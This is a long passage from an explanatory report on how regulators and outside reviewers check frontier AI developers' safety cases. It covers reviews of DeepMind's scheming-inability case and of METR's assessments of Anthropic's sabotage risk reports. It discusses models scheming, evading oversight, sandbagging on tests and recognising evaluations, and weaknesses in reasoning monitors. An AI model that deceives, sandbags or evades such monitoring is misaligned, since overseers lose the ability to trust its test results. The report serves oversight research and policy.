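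An accurate summary can still leave out most of what a reviewer needs. In the cyberattack example, the developer could write that its model completed none of the 40 intrusion tasks and that the developer judged the risk to be low. This gives the result and the conclusion but not the reasoning that connects them. The reviewer would not learn that the developer tested an earlier checkpoint, and would have no log to check.

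SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban should discourage developers from inventing results. It may also discourage them from being precise, because a numbered claim with a stated threshold is easier to prove false than a general assurance. A regulator that wants explicit arguments may have to reassure developers that honest mistakes will count as good faith.

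The RAISE Act is broadly similar. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law covers large developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. New York has opened registration for these companies.

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much these audits help will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor who asks whether the developer followed its framework could confirm that the intrusion tests took place on schedule and that the right manager signed the results. The auditor would also have to ask whether forty tasks are enough and whether the tested model matches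 the released one. Haddon-Cave found that military auditors missed empty safety cases because they checked the process and not the substance.

News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, while lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do and what can go wrong. California may soon require more than disclosure, since the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in November 2026.

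### The UK relies on cooperation

The UK, where safety cases became common, does not require one for frontier AI. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including a lack of safety evidence before release and of independent verification of safety claims. The AI Security Institute tests models and has expertise, but it is not a regulator. The committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will have access to new models, or that any action will follow when its assessment differs from the company's.

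Martino Lena gives a recent example of how much depends on the developer. Anthropic did not give the institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. Both decisions may have been reasonable, but a British official could not have required either.

Parliament could close one of the two gaps and leave the other open. If a law required developers to file evidence but gave nobody the staff or access to verify it, the files would go unread. A law that gave inspectors access without requiring an argument would leave them with plenty of logs but no statement of what developers were trying to prove with them.

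The committee also recommends a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. British safety cases grew out of goal-setting laws of this kind. A general duty might therefore lead to AI safety cases, but only if the law also required developers to show in advance how they would meet that duty.

It isn't clear who in the UK would receive such a case. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and notes that no single body coordinates AI regulation. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote to the business committee in September that the government was still considering the full range of possible interventions. Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) records the prime minister describing 30 November as the start of "a new conversation about AI". The UK may well adopt filing rules but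 has not yet chosen any.

### Making developers' choices visible

Martino Lena proposes a change to the EU's code that would affect what developers disclose but not what they decide. The AI Office would maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life where developers must make value judgements, perhaps following the code's existing stages from identifying risks to monitoring after release. Each developer would place its decisions in the taxonomy and explain the principles behind them. Officials could then compare companies, identify consistent outliers, and challenge their choices.

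One of her examples is how OpenAI scored refusals when it tested its GPT-6 Astra model for dangerous abilities. The model sometimes refused to attempt a task, and OpenAI counted these refusals as successes, on the cautious assumption that the model could have done the task if it had tried. OpenAI disclosed this rule, but nothing in its report distinguishes it from a purely technical choice.

The choice of how to count refusals can change a headline result. Suppose two developers test models that each refuse ten of the forty intrusion tasks and fail the other thirty. A developer that follows OpenAI's rule, which counts refusals as successes, would report 10 of 40, and one that counts them as failures would report 0 of 40. An official comparing the two figures would think the first model was more dangerous, although both models had behaved identically. If both developers had to declare their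 rule under the same heading, the official would see the difference immediately.

Another example is the monitoring of a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI reported that this had become harder and less reliable with Astra, but released the model anyway, treating its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. In a safety case, the argument would then rely less on monitoring and more on alignment, and a reviewer would want to know which claims had previously depended on the monitoring.

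The taxonomy would show that a developer had made such a choice, but not which claims depend on it. Developers could also come to fill it in as a formality, especially if they copied one another's explanations. It would work better if each entry had an identifier that developers could cite in their arguments.

### How detailed should a framework be?

Under SB 53, California trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies then verify the companies' claims. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe this approach in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The state still has to settle how detailed the safety frameworks should be, which companies they should cover, and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive.

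A specific framework is easier for an official to verify. Almost any test would satisfy a promise of "appropriate testing before release". If the framework names forty tasks, an official can check whether the developer ran them, but the tasks may be too easy for the next model. A developer could avoid this by stating the purpose of the tests in the framework and listing the current tasks in a linked document with its own version number.

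Developers already have an informal example to follow. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, shows how an imaginary developer might write a framework based mainly on the EU's code and partly on SB 53. It includes sections on what Model Reports contain and how they are updated. If several developers adopted its headings, regulators would find their documents easier to compare, even without an official template.

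The AI Office could get much of what is missing by asking for a short index with each Model Report, like the one in a linked argument. For each condition the developer lists, the index would also show which reasons in the justification that condition would undermine. Later changelogs could use the index's identifiers. The code already asks for most of this content, so the main addition would be the links. Nobody appears to have tested such an index with AI regulators, so the AI Office could start by trying it on one or two reports.

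### Cost, trade secrets and premature standards

More documentation takes time from people who could be improving the model's safety, and nuclear operators' experience shows how much paperwork can grow. The EU's code limits this burden by letting small companies give less detail, letting any company refer to reports it has already filed, and letting one Model Report cover several models if a reader could not understand them separately. Each allowance can make the reviewer's job harder, since part of the argument may now be in another document.

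Checking also takes up the regulator's staff time. The experts who led the drafting of the code supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. An index would mean some extra work for developers, but it could save the regulator's scarce specialists from reconstructing arguments that the developers already understand.

Trade secrets are a bigger obstacle where the main documents are public. In California, developers can redact trade secrets from what they publish, as long as they describe and justify the redactions where possible and keep the full text for five years. In the EU, the AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them, and the public gets at most a summary. EU officials can therefore see more of the evidence, but outside researchers have less chance to spot the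 officials' mistakes.

A public summary could keep each claim and the identifier of the test behind it while withholding the test itself, so outsiders would at least know what was missing. The full index would need strong protection, because a list of the assumptions that support a model's safeguards would also help an attacker.

The objection to early standards is harder to answer. Ziosi and colleagues warn that governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act too soon, and leave society exposed to serious risks if they wait. The American Enterprise Institute argues that AI changes too quickly for prescriptive rules, so regulation should start with required transparency. Martino Lena also thinks fixed safety standards may be the wrong target.

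These arguments are strongest against fixed tests and thresholds, which can become obsolete within months, and weaker against identifiers, dates and links. But even a simple form can contain an outdated assumption. For example, a form designed for a single model would work badly for a team of agents built from several models. The experts who drafted the EU's code recommended reviewing it regularly, for instance every two years, and a filing standard would probably need to change more often.

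The table compares what each regime gives a reviewer.

| Regime | What a reviewer receives | Argument that the risk is acceptable | Links from claims to evidence | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Framework, Model Report with test results and samples, incident reports | Required, with the conditions that would undo it | Not required | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; the AI Office can run its own tests |
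| California, SB 53 | Published framework, summaries of risk assessments, incident reports | Not required | Not required | Not required, but developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Published framework, incident reports | Not required | Not required | No annual audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from the start of 2027) | Published framework, incident reports | Not required | Not required | Annual audit from 2028 |
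| UK | Whatever developers agree to share | Not required | Not required | Tests by the AI Security Institute, if the developer cooperates |

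## What happened when outsiders reviewed AI developers' safety cases?

Outside reviewers have published reviews of safety arguments from two AI developers. Google DeepMind presented its argument as a CAE diagram, while Anthropic writes long prose reports. None of the reviewers was a regulator, but unlike the participants in the format experiments, they checked real arguments about real AI models. The two cases have different subjects, and their reviewers had different skills, amounts of time and access to evidence, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of format.

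### DeepMind's argument in eight boxes

The DeepMind case concerns *scheming*, in which a model knowingly and covertly pursues a goal that its developer does not share. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* that the models they tested could not cause severe harm this way. They say a model would need both *stealth*, the ability to get around human oversight, and *situational awareness*, an understanding of itself and its circumstances. The diagram has five claims and three items of evidence.

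| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned | The next two claims together |
| Severe harm would take both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness | Threat modelling |
| The model does not have both abilities | Either of the next two claims |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | It passed 2 of 5 tests |
| The model lacks basic situational awareness | It passed 3 of 11 tests |

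The diagram labels one step "AND" and the other "OR", so a reader can tell which failures would undermine the top claim. If a model had situational awareness, the claim would still stand as long as the model lacked stealth. But if a model could cause severe harm without either ability, neither set of test results would support the claim.

Phuong and colleagues also state that the argument is valid only until a model passes at least 80% of the tests in both sets, which means four of the five and nine of the eleven. They admit that the exact figures are somewhat arbitrary, but a regulator can see them and ask for different ones.

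The boxes in the diagram don't show how hard each test is to pass. "Top human-level" refers to the 95th percentile of people, but DeepMind had tested too few people to measure that. A model therefore passes a stealth test by outdoing the better half of the people who tried it, and two of the tests had only five participants each. The lower threshold is cautious because it makes a model more likely to count as capable, but a reviewer who saw only "2 of 5" in the diagram would not know that DeepMind had lowered it.

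### What the structure exposed

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review by six people who each gave it about a day a week for three months, or four person-months in total. They used the Assurance 2.0 method. Two of them each took one branch of the argument, examined every element, and then criticised the other's findings. They recorded their doubts on the diagram, beside the claims they affected.

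The review found an incomplete top claim, undefined terms, steps without side warrants, and defeaters that DeepMind had raised but not resolved. The reviewers also listed the "OR" as a breach of CAE's rules. That seems the least troubling fault for a regulator, because the word gives readers information that the arrows in a GSN diagram would leave out.

Barrett and colleagues' most useful finding was that a label in DeepMind's safety case misdescribed the evidence it referred to. The version they reviewed labelled its evidence that workplace oversight prevents severe harm "threat modelling and examples". They found neither, only a short paragraph arguing that oversight of employees has historically stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging a company. They judged this to be an intuitive analogy.

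The label named the evidence, so the reviewers knew what to look for. In a prose report, the same paragraph would have looked like background, and a reader might never have asked for the threat modelling. However, someone who read only the diagram would have assumed the threat modelling existed.

The reviewers also checked the sources cited for the claim that severe harm requires "basic" situational awareness. They thought the sources showed that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, but not that the basic level is the minimum needed for severe harm.

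The reviewers' second counterexample to the premise about oversight, after the CrowdStrike failure, was a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. The release sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers used their own definition, which sets the financial threshold at $1 billion from a single incident. Knight Capital's loss falls short of that, so it counts against the premise only under a looser definition. The CrowdStrike failure still counts against the premise, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone.

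The reviewers found that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that the model does not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's own tasks. They found only weak support for the claim the safety case needs, that the model lacks the abilities that would matter in real use. They gave these ratings in words because the items of evidence overlapped and any probabilities would have been highly subjective. The two people who weighed the evidence said the exercise made them examine it properly, although its outputs were not directly useful.

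The reviewers also objected that DeepMind had not ruled out *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. This doubt affects both branches, because each relies on test scores. The diagram has no box for the assumption that the model tried its best, so the branches look more independent than they are. The untested checkpoint in the cyberattack example caused the same problem.

### What the reviewers had to reconstruct

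The eight-box diagram set out the steps of DeepMind's argument but did not define the system or the deployment it covered. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, memory and safeguards. The case covered "internal deployment", but DeepMind did not specify which teams would use the model, for what, or under whose supervision. The term could have meant use by a few researchers or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android.

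The safety case also didn't define "severe harm". DeepMind had written in another paper that society should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers replied that, until society agrees, the developer has to state the scale of harm its case covers, because otherwise nobody can review the case.

The reviewers also identified for themselves how the model could lead to severe harm, and judged how much rigour a system with those risks would need. Conventional safety engineers normally supply both analyses. Some of the four person-months therefore went into writing parts of the case rather than checking it. The reviewers noted that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing. Instead, DeepMind clarified the top claim before the review started and could comment on the reviewers' draft near the end.

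Most of their recommendations to future reviewers are about content. Reviewers should obtain:

- the purpose of the case and the decision it supports;
- a definition of the safety property, with reasons for choosing it;
- a description of the whole system and of the setting where people will use it;
- the analyses that identify hazards and measure risks;
- the period for which the case holds, and the reason for choosing it;
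- the developer's view of which parts are weakest.

The period matters because the argument relies on the model lacking certain abilities, and DeepMind is trying to improve some of them. Situational awareness, for example, makes a model more useful as a product. The reviewers therefore wanted the case to explain what behaviour would invalidate it.

They also advise reviewers to analyse the risks themselves before reading the developer's analysis, much as ONR tells its nuclear inspectors to do. A prose report could meet all of these recommendations, and using a diagram would not guarantee meeting any of them.

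### Anthropic's prose and METR's ratings

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the first in a series of risk reports, written as practice for possible obligations under the company's own safety policy. Anthropic published it with an internal review and an outside review from METR. METR next gave a detailed review to the report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. In that report, Anthropic argued that the risk of the model's own actions contributing significantly to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible.

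METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) divided this argument into 15 claims and rated each one. Anthropic had already separated twelve of them, eight about pathways to catastrophe and four giving general reasons to think the risk is low. Two of the other three were overall conclusions. The last was that low risk on all eight pathways means low risk overall. METR accepted this claim, which is the kind of side claim that Assurance 2.0 requires.

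| Type of claim | Number | Significant problems of rigour | Sufficient information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall conclusions | 2 | 2 | 1 (the other had no rating) | Agreed with 1, mostly agreed with 1 |
| The pathways and the step that combines them | 9 | 3 | 9 | Agreed with 6, mostly agreed with 3 |
| General reasons | 4 | 3 | 4 | Agreed with 2, mostly agreed with 1, uncertain about 1 |
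| Total | 15 | 8 | 14 | Agreed with 9, mostly agreed with 5, uncertain about 1 |

"Sufficient" meant that METR found at most minor problems with how clearly Anthropic presented the evidence. A "significant" problem created real uncertainty about a claim but did not overturn the main conclusion. METR agreed with that conclusion, so the table describes a case that reviewers could understand well and mostly believed, although they thought more than half of its parts were poorly argued.

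Some of the problems are easy to create when writing in prose. METR complained twice that Anthropic had not spelled out the reasoning behind a sentence. Another passage combined the claim that Anthropic would catch a certain kind of problem with the claim that the problem would not be catastrophic if missed, and METR could not tell how much of the argument depended on each. METR also objected to the term "plain-text", which blurred the difference between being made of text and being easy to interpret. Anthropic never stated how often, or in what way, a model would have to misbehave before the company would conclude that it had dangerous goals. This left readers without a figure to dispute, unlike DeepMind's 80%, which may be arbitrary.

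The three pathways with significant problems all relied on Anthropic's *alignment assessment*, a set of tests and investigations meant to reveal whether the model has harmful goals. METR doubted that the assessment was sensitive enough, partly because a model may recognise that it is being tested. It traced this doubt upward to the pathways that depended on the assessment and marked them down. An index would help with this kind of tracing, but the reviewers managed it in a prose report. An inspector who received only one of the three pathways could easily have treated its weakness as a problem with that pathway alone.

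The 2025 pilot report assumed that no other major AI developer was using Claude models at scale, since another company might have weaker safeguards. METR also noticed that the Opus 4.6 report no longer listed this among its key assumptions, although its argument about sabotage at other developers still depended on it. METR had read the earlier report, but a reviewer who hadn't would have had little reason to look for the assumption unless Anthropic had published a changelog showing its removal.

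### The survey behind "0 of 16"

The report's main evidence on how well the model could work alone was a survey of 16 staff members. Anthropic wrote that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting tools. METR compared this with the *system card*, the technical document that accompanies a model's release, and found that three participants had first said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers to no after Anthropic followed up with them.

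The final count of "0 of 16" was accurate, but five of the sixteen people had changed their answers after their employer contacted them, which makes it weaker evidence than if all sixteen had said no from the start. METR could not tell how much the follow-up had pressured them. If "0 of 16" had linked to the original answers, any reader could have raised the same question without searching a second document.

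Survey counts were again a problem in a separate Anthropic report from February 2026, which argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. It also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk. METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research.

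The model was probably safe in this respect, but the document did not establish that, which would leave a licensing authority with an awkward choice. An ONR inspector could return such a document. METR had no licensing decision to make, so it could publish both judgements.

### What METR learned by asking

For the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report and a draft of its internal review. The two organisations shared a Slack channel, and METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points.

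Some of Anthropic's private answers changed METR's ratings. METR had originally recorded a significant information problem about how Anthropic scanned its training tasks for rewards that might encourage a model to seek power. After Anthropic sent further results and described a human check, METR downgraded the problem to minor. Without this exchange, at least one of the 14 "sufficient" ratings would have been lower. METR also dropped three other minor issues after receiving private answers.

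Anthropic's answers also revealed new weaknesses. METR learned that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the training tasks, though a basic human review suggested that those tasks were no more worrying than the rest. Anthropic disclosed that one set of experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This disclosure made the model seem slightly less worrying but made METR slightly more inclined to expect uncaught mistakes in the other experiments.

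Not all of this information reached the report. A regulator who received the same report a month later would have to ask the same questions, unless the developer had added its answers. Anthropic added some of them. METR received the report on 11 February, sent its draft review on 25 February, and got a revised report on 3 March. Its updated review dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. One of the significant issues had been that Anthropic did not clearly state what abilities a model would need to carry out sabotage. Ideally, the statement would be one that tests could prove wrong.

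### When the evidence stays private

The public version of the Opus 4.6 report had five redacted passages. Anthropic said it redacted four to protect intellectual property and one to protect public safety. METR read all five and checked each against the stated reason. It thought one of the four was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property, and that Anthropic could have published part of another passage with little downside. But it judged that publishing the five passages would not have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk, and none of them had much influence on its own conclusions.

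Later reviews were less reassuring about redaction. In an October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the company's August report. They called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk had been low as of July, as Anthropic claimed. However, examples Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

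A member of the public could have traced the safety case's claims about monitoring to all the published evidence and still been too confident in them, whatever the safety case's format.

Jurkovic and colleagues at METR agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models had limited abilities, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A regulator who recorded only that the reviewers agreed would miss that their agreement might not hold for the next, more capable model.

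METR then got much more direct access to the evidence. Abdullahi (2026) reported in October, in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, that METR's researchers could now use Anthropic's internal systems much as employees do. The reviewers used this access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They could freely publish their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and explained that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

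| METR's review | What METR could see | What withholding evidence meant for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 | The unredacted report, a draft internal review and private answers | Little difference to the conclusions |
| Misalignment section, October 2026 | The internal report | Monitoring looked stronger than METR thought it was |
| Research acceleration, November 2026 | The private report and extensive internal data | Most of the evidence METR found most informative was missing |

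Redaction can also remove a qualification but leave the claim it qualified. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. The public sentence is consistent with all of this but sounds much more certain.

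This uncertainty affected how METR judged the company's safety thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

As a partial remedy, Barrett and colleagues suggest that a developer that has to keep evidence confidential should state that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument, and let trusted reviewers see it where possible. A regulator with both versions should also ask for a list of every claim whose wording differs between them.

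Anthropic could also have vetoed METR's March and October reviews. It did not, and the only redaction in March was a rewording of one minor issue. METR wanted future agreements to let Anthropic redact sensitive details but not block publication. A regulator with legal powers would not need the developer's permission to reach a decision, though it might still have to keep some of its reasons confidential.

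### How much did format matter?

The reviews differed in nearly everything that could affect what a reviewer finds.

| | DeepMind's case | Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report |
|---|---|---|
| Form | CAE diagram with short explanations | Prose with numbered claims and pathways |
| Subject | Whether a model has the abilities to cause harm by scheming | Whether a model's own actions could lead to catastrophe |
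| Reviewers | Six people with mixed expertise, some new to safety cases | A small team at an organisation that tests AI models |
| Time | Four person-months over three months | Three weeks from the first draft to the updated review; staff hours not published |
| Contact | A clarification at the start and comments on a draft | Answers to more than two dozen questions |
| Evidence | Public documents | Public documents, redacted passages and private answers |

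METR's review of the prose report was shorter, but METR had already reviewed Anthropic's pilot, had measured several Claude models itself, and could ask when something was unclear. Barrett and colleagues had to work out what system they were reviewing. The shorter review therefore doesn't show that prose is quicker to check.

Reviewers found missing reasons in both formats, so experts, at least, could still detect that kind of fault in prose. The diagram probably made certain faults easier to locate. It attached the promise of "threat modelling and examples" to a specific premise, whereas in Anthropic's report, METR had to work out for itself which pathways relied on the alignment assessment and look in another document to learn how the survey answers had changed.

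METR's access explains several of its findings better than the format does. METR could not have learned about the failed scans, the flawed experiments or the weaknesses in monitoring from the public text, however it was laid out. It noticed the missing assumption about other developers because of its experience. If Barrett and colleagues had been able to ask DeepMind two dozen questions, they might have quickly settled the meaning of "severe harm".

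The most serious objections in both reviews were scientific. Barrett and colleagues doubted that tests of a model's behaviour could establish that it lacks a dangerous ability. METR doubted that Anthropic's tests could establish that its model lacked harmful goals, and thought the evidence on the limits of the model's abilities was thin. Both teams were questioning the inference from test results to a claim about real use. A clearer format can help a reviewer find that inference sooner, but judging it still requires knowledge of AI testing.

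The reviewers also asked different questions. METR asked whether Anthropic had argued well and whether its conclusion was true, and used outside evidence for the second question. It was more confident about Opus 4.6 because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Barrett and colleagues tried to show that DeepMind's system was not safe to deploy, and held the case to the standard they would expect for a high-risk decision. That standard may explain the harsher verdict on the diagram more than the diagram itself does.

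Anthropic has since split its prose into smaller parts. The contents list of its August 2026 *Risk Report* includes a section of definitions, a summary of the core argument, and eight numbered claims about misalignment, two of which have four subclaims each. A reader can see from the headings alone that Claim 3 describes a certain kind of undetected misalignment as "very unlikely", while its four subclaims use only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together, the subclaims can justify the stronger wording only if they are at least partly independent, so a reviewer should look for assumptions they share.

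The claim numbers are less useful for comparing one report with the next. In the Opus 4.6 report, Claim 3 was that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from Anthropic's assessment, and METR was uncertain about that claim. Claim 3 in the August report is a different claim, so an official who looked up METR's earlier rating of "Claim 3" would apply it to the wrong one.

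## Can software or language models do part of the checking?

Ordinary software can do some of the checking easily and exactly. For example, if Anthropic had filed its claims as data with permanent identifiers, a simple program could have alerted an official that "Claim 3" in the August report was not the claim METR had rated. Language models can also generate possible objections to an argument, but less reliably. Nearly all the research on both kinds of checking comes from safety cases for cars, medical devices and other conventional systems.

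### What a machine-readable case contains

The main standard format is the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), published by the Object Management Group, a software standards body. A metamodel defines which kinds of record a file may contain and how they may connect. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* describes version 2.0, in which a case has three kinds of package. Argument packages hold the claims and their connections, artifact packages hold records of the evidence and who produced it, and terminology packages hold the vocabulary. Every claim has one of six status flags.

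| Flag | Meaning | Example from the cyberattack case |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted | The author supports the claim elsewhere in the file | The released model lacks the skill |
| Needs support | The author has not yet supported it | The testers drew out the model's full ability |
| Assumed | The author takes it as true without evidence | The released model would behave like the 14 March model |
| Axiomatic | The author treats it as an agreed fact | An attack needs both the skill and a way past the safeguards |
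| Defeated | Counter-evidence has shown it to be false | Nobody has got past the safeguards, after somebody does |
| As cited | Its truth depends on a claim in another package | A claim that a customer's case borrows from the developer's |

A regulator could use one search to list every claim marked "assumed" or "axiomatic". The regulator should read the axiomatic claims closely, because an author can avoid a demand for evidence just by marking a claim that way.

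In SACM, the connections are records too, and an author can attach the reasoning (the warrant) to each one. GSN has no separate place for it. The reasoning is optional in SACM, so a regulator that wanted it would have to require it.

The vocabulary can also link words to things outside the case. In the sentence "Hazard H1 is sufficiently mitigated", "H1" can point to an entry in the engineers' hazard log. In the cyberattack case, "the March checkpoint" and "the pre-release model" could both point to the stored model file. A program would then report that the two names refer to the same model.

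SACM does not specify how a record should point to an outside file, and tools for drawing GSN diagrams have often stored them in incompatible formats. A regulator would have to specify both how records point to files and how diagrams are stored. It could still use diagrams, since software can convert a GSN or CAE diagram into SACM.

### What ordinary software can check exactly

Once a case is in this form, a program can find several kinds of fault without any understanding of cyberattacks.

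| Fault | What the program looks for | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Missing link | An identifier that matches no record, or a file that will not open | Whether the linked evidence supports the claim |
| Circular reasoning | A route along the links that returns to its start | How to repair the argument |
| Unsupported claim | A claim with no support that the author has not flagged as assumed or axiomatic | Whether the flagged claims are reasonable |
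| Expired evidence | An expiry date that has passed | Whether the author chose a sensible date |
| Wrong model version | A test on a different file from the released model | Whether the difference matters |
| Withdrawn test | Every claim that the program can reach by tracing upward from the test | Which of those claims still stand |

The version check may be the most useful of these for AI. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes a standard record for each safety result, with fields for the property, a plain description, the metric, the value, the test conditions and the evidence. The evidence field includes a *cryptographic hash*, a short code that software calculates from a file and that changes if the file changes. The 14 March model and the released model would have different hashes even if the developer gave them the same name, and a program would flag the tests behind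 both legs of the argument. In the linked and GSN versions, someone had to notice the mismatch first.

Altering a single number in the model's file changes its hash, so a different hash doesn't show that the model behaves differently. The record also has to cover the instructions, tools and safeguards around the model, because the developer can change those without changing the hash.

Zhao also connects the records in a graph and has software block any release that breaks a set policy. For example, a system might count as "truthful" only if its data and its document search have both passed their checks. This makes it hard to release a model with a required test missing, but someone still has to choose the rules. One of Zhao's examples combines two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and conservatively gives the pair the lower score. Suppose each score is the share of attacks that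 the model handles correctly, and the system succeeds only when both models do. If the models never fail on the same attack, the system succeeds against only 40% of attacks. The software would still report 0.6, so a regulator should ask for the warrant behind each rule.

### Tracing the effects of a model update

*ACCESS* (2024) cites a study that found engineers mostly managed the effects of changes on a safety case by hand, sometimes without any record of which parts of the system the case referred to. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat and Graydon, 2014) proposes highlighting some of these effects automatically.

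*Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) describes one such program, which takes the old and new versions of the system, a list of the differences, the safety case in GSN, and a table that links parts of the system to parts of the case. The program returns a list of elements in the case, each with a label. In a related method by Kokaly and colleagues, the labels are "reuse", "recheck" and "revise".

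Suppose the developer in the cyberattack example retrains its model a month after filing the case. The record that the 14 March model completed 0 of 40 tasks is still true, so the developer can reuse it. Two claims need rechecking, namely that the released model lacks the skill and that its safeguards stop attackers. The shared assumption needs revising, because "the released model" now means a different file. The regulator could start with the two claims and the assumption instead of rereading the whole case.

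According to *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025), the method by Kokaly and colleagues finds every element affected by a change, but also flags some that the change did not affect. It can still miss an affected element if the relevant link was never recorded. Too many false alarms could also be dangerous, because a reviewer who gets hundreds of flags with every update may start dismissing them in bulk.

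Stopping the tracing when a result has not changed would reduce the work. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024), a paper on automated driving, describes software that first reruns only the checks that a change directly affects. If those results stay the same, the checks that depend on them may not need rerunning. In the cyberattack case, the tracing could stop if the new model also completed 0 of 40 tasks. But the same score would be weaker evidence if the testers had half as much time, so the program should compare the test conditions as well as the scores.

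*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) recommends using automation to maintain low-impact claims and having people handle high-stakes ones. The regulator should decide which claims belong in each group, because a developer in a hurry has a reason to rate its claims as low-impact.

AI systems also change in more ways than the systems these methods were designed for. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) lists generated code, updated prompts and new tools, and warns that changes can come too fast for people to maintain the case by hand. It adds that AI tools may select or summarise the evidence. If a language model chose which test transcripts to include, the case depends on that choice, and the file should record it.

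### Language models as reviewers

Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could carry out Kelly's four review steps. They gave the models four published cases as structured text and used a fifth as a worked example. The cases covered car systems, an infusion pump and a messaging server, and had only 24 to 76 elements each. Four models reviewed every case separately for each step, with three levels of instruction. Yu and colleagues ran each combination five times, which produced 960 reviews.

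There was no answer key. One of the researchers rated all the reviews for how informative, coherent and useful they were, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The table shows the average across these three qualities.

| Model | Description of the step only | With detailed sub-steps | With sub-steps and a worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 2.02 | 1.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
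| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.33 | 2.49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.58 | 2.53 |

Detailed instructions helped every model. The models generally did best on the structure of the argument, which ordinary software can check exactly, but they made mistakes even there. They consistently found at least half of the duplicate labels, but not always all of them, and they missed some unsupported claims. In the infusion pump case, two different claims had the label G3 and only one lacked support, but Gemini reported that both did.

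The language models were less useful for criticising the argument. With the fullest instructions, their usefulness ratings for that step ranged from 3.0 to 3.55. Still, DeepSeek-R1 generated a good question about whether the operating logs in one of the car cases were enough to support both a claim about design and a claim about operation. A program could have detected that the two claims shared logs, but not that the logs might not cover both subjects.

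The models also flagged documents that the cases cited but the researchers had not supplied. The researchers considered these comments unhelpful because professionals on the project would already know the documents. A regulator might find the comments more useful, since it may not have the documents either.

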